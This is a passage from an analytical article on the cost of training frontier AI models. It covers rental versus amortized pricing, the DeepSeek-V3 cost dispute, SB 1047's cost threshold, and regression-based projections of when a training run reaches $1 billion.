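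At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu use, Llama 3.1 would have cost between $46 million and $92 million. Its $170 million estimate and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 are therefore based on very different hourly prices and aren't directly comparable.

### Rents that rose as the chips aged

The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Rents had previously fallen for more than two years, and most observers expected them to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and freely downloadable models. Supply also tightened as memory became much more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Some customers renewed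 H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

Under the study's depreciation curve, an H100 loses about 13% of its value over five months, regardless of demand. Rents rose between October and March, so the gap between a rental estimate and an amortized one would have widened by more than half. Any fixed rule for converting one into the other, such as doubling the amortized cost, therefore works only for the period it came from.

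The gap between the two price series has also narrowed. The broad index was about twice the contract price in early 2024 but only about 20% above it in March 2026. Using a public price today will probably produce a smaller error than it did for a 2024 model.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that matched or beat leading American ones on many tests, and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main stage of training ran on 2,048 chips for just under two months and took 2.664 million of those hours, and later stages took the rest.

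DeepSeek's technical report stated that the $5.6 million covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to measure its effect. Much of the public discussion omitted this qualification and treated the figure as the cost of building a frontier model.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million headline figure wrong. They compared it to presenting the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product. One of V3's main techniques, which reduces memory use, had taken a team several months of work and computing to develop. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of, had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost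 of operating them at $944 million.

These sums can't replace the $5.6 million, because they cover hardware that the two companies also used for research, serving customers and trading. If the estimate of 50,000 GPUs is right, V3's training took less than 1% of the hours those chips could supply in a year. The $1.6 billion measures capital, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of V3 itself.

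Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a narrower objection in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Lambert thought experiments for V3's main training stage had probably used two to four times the reported compute. Including the final run, the total would be three to five times the published figure, or about $17 million to $28 million at $2 an hour. That multiple is above the median of 2.2 in the study by Cottier and colleagues, but roughly in line with the later evidence from company accounts. Lambert relied on knowledge of how such labs work and had no direct evidence from DeepSeek. The team on Tülu 3, one of Lambert's own projects, fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a method.

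Lambert also put DeepSeek's total running costs at closer to $500 million a year, counting chips, electricity and a technical team that included the paper's 139 authors. Lambert called it "deceptive" to price a model by the market rate for its final run, but later added that the criticism applied mainly to how the public had read the figure, since DeepSeek had stated the figure's limits.

Epoch AI defended the figure as the cost of one run. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). The hours DeepSeek reported imply that its chips ran at only about 23% of their peak speed. Such low efficiency makes under-reporting unlikely, and Epoch AI found the reported hours,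 if anything, high for such a model.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula for training costs to DeepSeek-V3 and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is close to the reported number and supports it. Its predicted cost is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mostly because it assumes a lower price for computing.

The $2 hourly price was reasonable for the time. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 an hour in the last quarter of 2024, and MiniMax's figures for the H800 work out to almost the same price. However, DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers, according to Patel and colleagues, so the price is notional. The $5.6 million is a sound estimate of what the run would have cost a renter, but developing V3 almost certainly cost several times more.

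The cost gap between DeepSeek and American models also came partly from the hourly rates used. HAI discusses DeepSeek's $6 million alongside its own figure of $170 million for Llama 3.1, about thirty times as much. Llama 3.1 used only eleven times as many chip-hours. The remaining factor of almost three comes from pricing DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 each and Llama 3.1's at about $5.50.

### A legal threshold at cloud prices

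SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to calculate training costs from cloud prices, even if they owned their chips. The bill would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Until 2027, it would have covered a new model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

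Estimates of Llama 3.1's training cost fall on both sides of the bill's $100 million threshold, at $50 million amortized and $170 million in the AI Index. The bill ruled out the amortized figure, but the phrase "average market prices" would still have been open to dispute. The run would have cost $77 million to $95 million at early 2024 prices for one-year contracts, and $178 million at the broad index price. The bill would not have covered the model anyway, because its training took only 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which was below the compute threshold.

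At first, the cost test would rarely have exempted a model just above the limit on operations. At the speed Llama 3.1's chips achieved, 10²⁶ operations take about 81 million H100-hours, which cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.23 an hour. Prices for the middle half of one-year contracts stayed above that rate between 2023 and April 2026. The test would have started to exempt models only after newer chips made each operation much cheaper.

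## Fitting the trend and projecting it

The estimated cost of one training run can be off by a factor of three or four, but a growth rate fitted to dozens of such estimates can still be accurate if the errors don't drift over time. For example, overstating every model's cost by 50% would not change the estimated growth rate. Cottier and colleagues are therefore more confident in their trend than in the cost of any single model.

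### How the regression works

The authors fit a straight line to the logarithm of each model's cost:

log₁₀(cost) = a + b × publication date in years

The slope b is the yearly growth in orders of magnitude, so costs multiply by 10ᵇ each year. For the amortized estimates, b is 0.38, which means costs grow by a factor of 2.4 per year. If the fit used raw costs instead of their logarithms, a few very expensive models such as GPT-4 would determine almost the whole fit.

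The fitted line accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so many models lie far from it. The 90% interval around the growth rate describes the uncertainty in the average trend, not the range of likely costs for the next model.

The choice of models matters as much as the fitting. From a database of 796 notable models, the study took the 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. It then kept only those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. This threshold rises as frontier models use more compute, and models below it can't affect the result.

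| Cost measured | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and electricity | 2.4x | 2.0–2.9x | 41 |
| Amortized, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0x | 2.4–3.7x | 22 |
| Cloud rental | 2.5x | 2.1–3.1x | 36 |
| Hardware acquisition | 2.5x | 2.1–3.0x | 40 |

These differences compound quickly. Over eight years, growth of 2.0x a year multiplies costs by about 250, and growth of 2.9x a year multiplies them by about 5,000.

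### Why the price basis barely changes the slope

Rental estimates average about twice the amortized ones, but the two growth rates are nearly the same. Doubling every model's cost adds log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, to each cost's logarithm, which moves the fitted line up by that amount without changing its slope.

The gap varies between models, so the slopes could have differed. If the difference between 0.38 and 0.40 orders of magnitude a year were real, the gap would have widened by about 45% over eight years. But the two samples also contain different models, and Cottier and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the rates. The agreement is little evidence that the chip-hour estimates are accurate, because both methods use the same ones. If outsiders increasingly underestimate the chip-hours of newer models, both growth rates are too low.

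Acquisition cost should have grown more slowly than amortized cost, because training times grew about 1.2x a year and a longer run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value. Dividing the 2.4x annual growth in amortized cost by 1.2 gives expected growth of 2x a year in acquisition cost, but the regression gives 2.5x. The paper attributes the discrepancy to differences in which AI models each analysis included. Changing the sample can therefore shift the estimated growth rate by about as much as the uncertainty shown by the interval.

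### Why dropping TPUs does change it

Removing the models trained on Google's TPUs raises the growth rate of amortized cost from 2.4x to 3.0x a year. A uniform discount on TPUs would not have this effect if the TPU models were spread evenly over the period. The study estimates that every generation of TPU cost close to half as much as an equally fast GPU, so changes in the relative price of TPUs aren't the main reason for the difference.

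The likelier reason is that the very low estimated costs of some of Google's largest late models pull down the right-hand end of the line. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its estimated cost is $30 million, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. Google avoided Nvidia's markup, and, as Cottier and colleagues point out, the TPU v4 had lost more than half its value under the depreciation formula by the time Gemini Ultra's training began.

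For a developer that buys Nvidia chips, 3.0x is probably the better guide. It is based on GPU prices, which are more certain than the TPU estimates, and its trend line fits better, accounting for 77% of the variation. But it leaves out nearly half the sample and most of the work of one leading developer.

### Testing the other assumptions

Changing the depreciation rate changes the cost estimates but has no significant effect on their growth, even at the extreme rate of 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. Changing the assumed dates didn't affect the growth rate either, because it changes the costs of early and late models by similar proportions. When Cottier and colleagues assumed that developers received their chips sooner and started training 15 days later, average costs fell by 4%. When they assumed a longer wait for the chips and a start 60 days earlier, costs rose by 10%.

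The results were also similar when the paper selected the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten. Selecting models by how far their compute lay above the historical trend, which excluded many of the earlier models, gave a flatter line. The paper rejects this rule because it sets an artificially flat minimum for entry, and because models outside the frontier influence the trend it relies on. These reasons are reasonable, but the result shows that the slope depends on what counts as a frontier model.

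The first version of the study, from May 2024, gave almost the same growth rates from slightly more models. It put amortized growth at 2.4x from 45 models, rental growth at 2.6x from 40, and growth without TPUs at 2.9x from 23. It gave a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x for amortized growth, while the revision reports 90% intervals. The revised interval is narrower, but it wouldn't be at the same confidence level.

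Some of the revised text also seems to be left over from the first version. It still gives 2.9x for growth without TPUs, while the new table gives 3.0x. The significance tests are identical in both versions even though the data changed, so they may not have been rerun.

### When does a run reach $1 billion?

Cottier and colleagues project that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They start from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and apply growth of 2.4x a year:

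Years needed = log(1,000 ÷ 40) ÷ log(2.4) = 3.7

That gives a date of November 2026. The other dates in the table are calculated from the study's growth rates, with the rental starting price taken from the 2024 AI Index.

| Starting cost for GPT-4 | Growth per year | Reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million, amortized | 2.0x | November 2027 |
| $40 million, amortized | 2.4x | November 2026 |
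| $40 million, amortized | 2.9x or 3.0x | February or March 2026 |
| $78 million, rental | 2.5x | End of 2025 |
| $800 million, acquisition | 2.5x | June 2023 |

The trend lines for amortized and rental cost cross $1 billion about eleven months apart. The line for acquisition cost crosses it only three months after GPT-4's release. Readers can't check a prediction of a "billion-dollar training run" unless it specifies the kind of cost.

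Uncertainty about GPT-4's cost affects the projection even more than uncertainty about the growth rate. If costs grow 2.4x a year, a projection from the low end of GPT-4's error range ($12 million) reaches $1 billion in April 2028, and one from the high end ($160 million) reaches it in April 2025. This spread is three years, compared with about 20 months for the 90% interval on the growth rate.

The projection also starts from GPT-4, an unusually expensive model. A line fitted to Epoch AI's current table of training costs gives about $3 million for a typical model in March 2023, less than a tenth of GPT-4's cost. The projection therefore assumes that the most expensive model's cost grows as fast as the average for the whole group. If the fitted trend continued, a typical model would not cost $1 billion until around the end of 2028.

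Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise faster. In April 2024 he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. No public estimate of the amortized cost of a model released in 2024 comes near that. The highest in Epoch AI's table is $50 million, for Llama 3.1.

### Grok 4 and the faster trend since 2020

The best later test of the projection is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates its amortized training cost at $500 million. Projecting from GPT-4 at 2.4x per year gives about $305 million for that date, so the estimate is roughly 1.6 times the projection. The growth rate without TPUs gives about $510 million, almost exactly the estimate. But one model isn't enough to determine which rate is right, because within the study's error range, Grok 4's true cost could be anywhere from $150 million to $2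 billion.

Epoch AI now publishes two different growth rates for training costs. Its trends page, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5x a year, while its older chart still gives 2.4x. Training costs growing 3.5x a year from GPT-4's level would have reached $1 billion in October 2025, more than a year earlier than at 2.4x. The older chart's title, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), implies growth of 2.8x a year rather than 2.4x.

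The older chart comes with a table of 59 models, so anyone can refit the line for different periods and kinds of model. The results below are calculated from Epoch AI's rounded costs.

| Models included | Number | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2016–2023 | 51 | 2.4x |
| All, 2016–2025 | 59 | 2.7x |
| Language models, 2016–2025 | 44 | 3.3x |
| Language models, 2020–2025 | 33 | 4.0x |
| All, 2020–2025 | 38 | 4.6x |

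The difference comes from both the period and the sample, but more from the period. Stopping in 2023, as the study did, reproduces its 2.4x growth rate. Adding the eight models from 2024 and 2025 brings the rate close to the one in the chart's title, and starting in 2020 raises it much further. Restricting the sample to language models has a smaller effect over the full period. Since 2020, it lowers the rate because it removes the table's image, vision and biology models, which were cheap and mostly date from 2021.

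The 3.5x figure has no stated period, but it appears next to a compute trend for frontier language models since 2020. The refit for those models has a 90% interval of about 3.1x to 5.2x, which includes 3.5x. Part of the difference comes from one outlier, a small model called LUKE with an estimated cost of $4,000. Without it, growth is 3.7x.

Compute trends imply a similar growth rate. If training compute grows 5x a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, costs should grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4x a year. The 1.49 figure covers only the years since 2023. Epoch AI's longer-run estimate of 1.35 gives 3.7x. These results support the 3.5x figure, unless Epoch AI derived it from the same division, in which case the agreement isn't evidence for it.

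Costs may have grown more slowly before 2020 partly because chips improved unusually fast, which let developers expand their training runs quickly without a matching rise in cost. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 cost $5,699 and performed 19 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The A100 of 2020 cost $15,000 and performed 312 trillion. Performance per dollar rose about sixfold in four years, or 60% a year, helped by new circuits designed for the matrix arithmetic used in AI.

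For a projection from today, the rate since 2020 is more relevant than the average since 2016, but it may not last. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, training times reach that limit around 2027. If they then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year, and cost growth from 3.4x to 2.4x. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster.

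### New models that cost less than old ones

A new model can cost less than the last even when the trend is rising. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, and GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million.

The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training then improves its behaviour and skills. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more post-training compute productively by training models to reason through problems. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute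 tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments, more post-training data and more time than using a smaller model, and competitors were pressuring the company to release something soon.

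The saving applies only to the final run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Final-run costs can therefore level off while development costs keep rising.

Claude models show a similar pattern. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the cost per operation that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Llama 3.1 and Grok 4, such a run costs at most $100 million to $130 million on an amortized basis, whereas the 2.4x line is above $450 million throughout 2026.

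Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew much faster. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger runs, but it did not clearly outperform its best competitors. This weakens the link between cost and capability, but it doesn't refute the regression, which selects models by compute, not quality. If the strongest models stop being the largest, they may drop out of the top ten by compute, and the fitted line will keep rising without including them.

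Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that this would be temporary. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, too fast to continue for much more than a year, and further gains would then require larger runs again. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also warned that "training compute" is becoming harder to define. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, part of the large model's compute arguably counts toward the cost of the small one.

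### Fewer models left to price

Newer data can't easily settle these questions, because developers disclose less than they used to. Outsiders usually estimate compute either from a model's parameters and training data or from its chips and training time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most compute-intensive models. When neither method works, researchers can infer compute from a model's test scores. To convert that estimate into a cost, they still have to guess which chips the developer used and how efficiently those chips ran.

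The number of models with cost estimates has fallen as a result. Epoch AI's cost table has seven models from 2023, seven from 2024, one from 2025 and none from 2026. The research and development chapter of the 2026 AI Index has sections on compute, power and carbon emissions, but none on training costs, which the previous two editions estimated.

Having so few data points makes the trend less certain and can also bias it. Grok 4 is the only model at the recent end of the trend line, and removing it lowers growth for language models since 2020 from 4.0x to 3.8x. Models now get cost estimates mainly when their developers or the press reveal the hardware, and those models may not be typical. The missing models could include some that cost far more to train than Grok 4, as well as many that cost less.

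For the same reason, nobody outside the companies can say whether the $1 billion projection has come true. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest amortized estimate in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026, that estimate had risen only about tenfold since GPT-4, to roughly half a billion dollars. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September. The 2.4x trend line crossed $1 billion two months later, but there was no public estimate of a run that expensive.

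The only estimate above $1 billion is the top of the rental range for GPT-4.5, $1.2 billion, which is unlikely. A single run above $1 billion also looks unlikely at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, since its accounts suggest that all its final runs in that period cost no more than $1 billion in total. No comparable accounts exist for OpenAI, Google or xAI.
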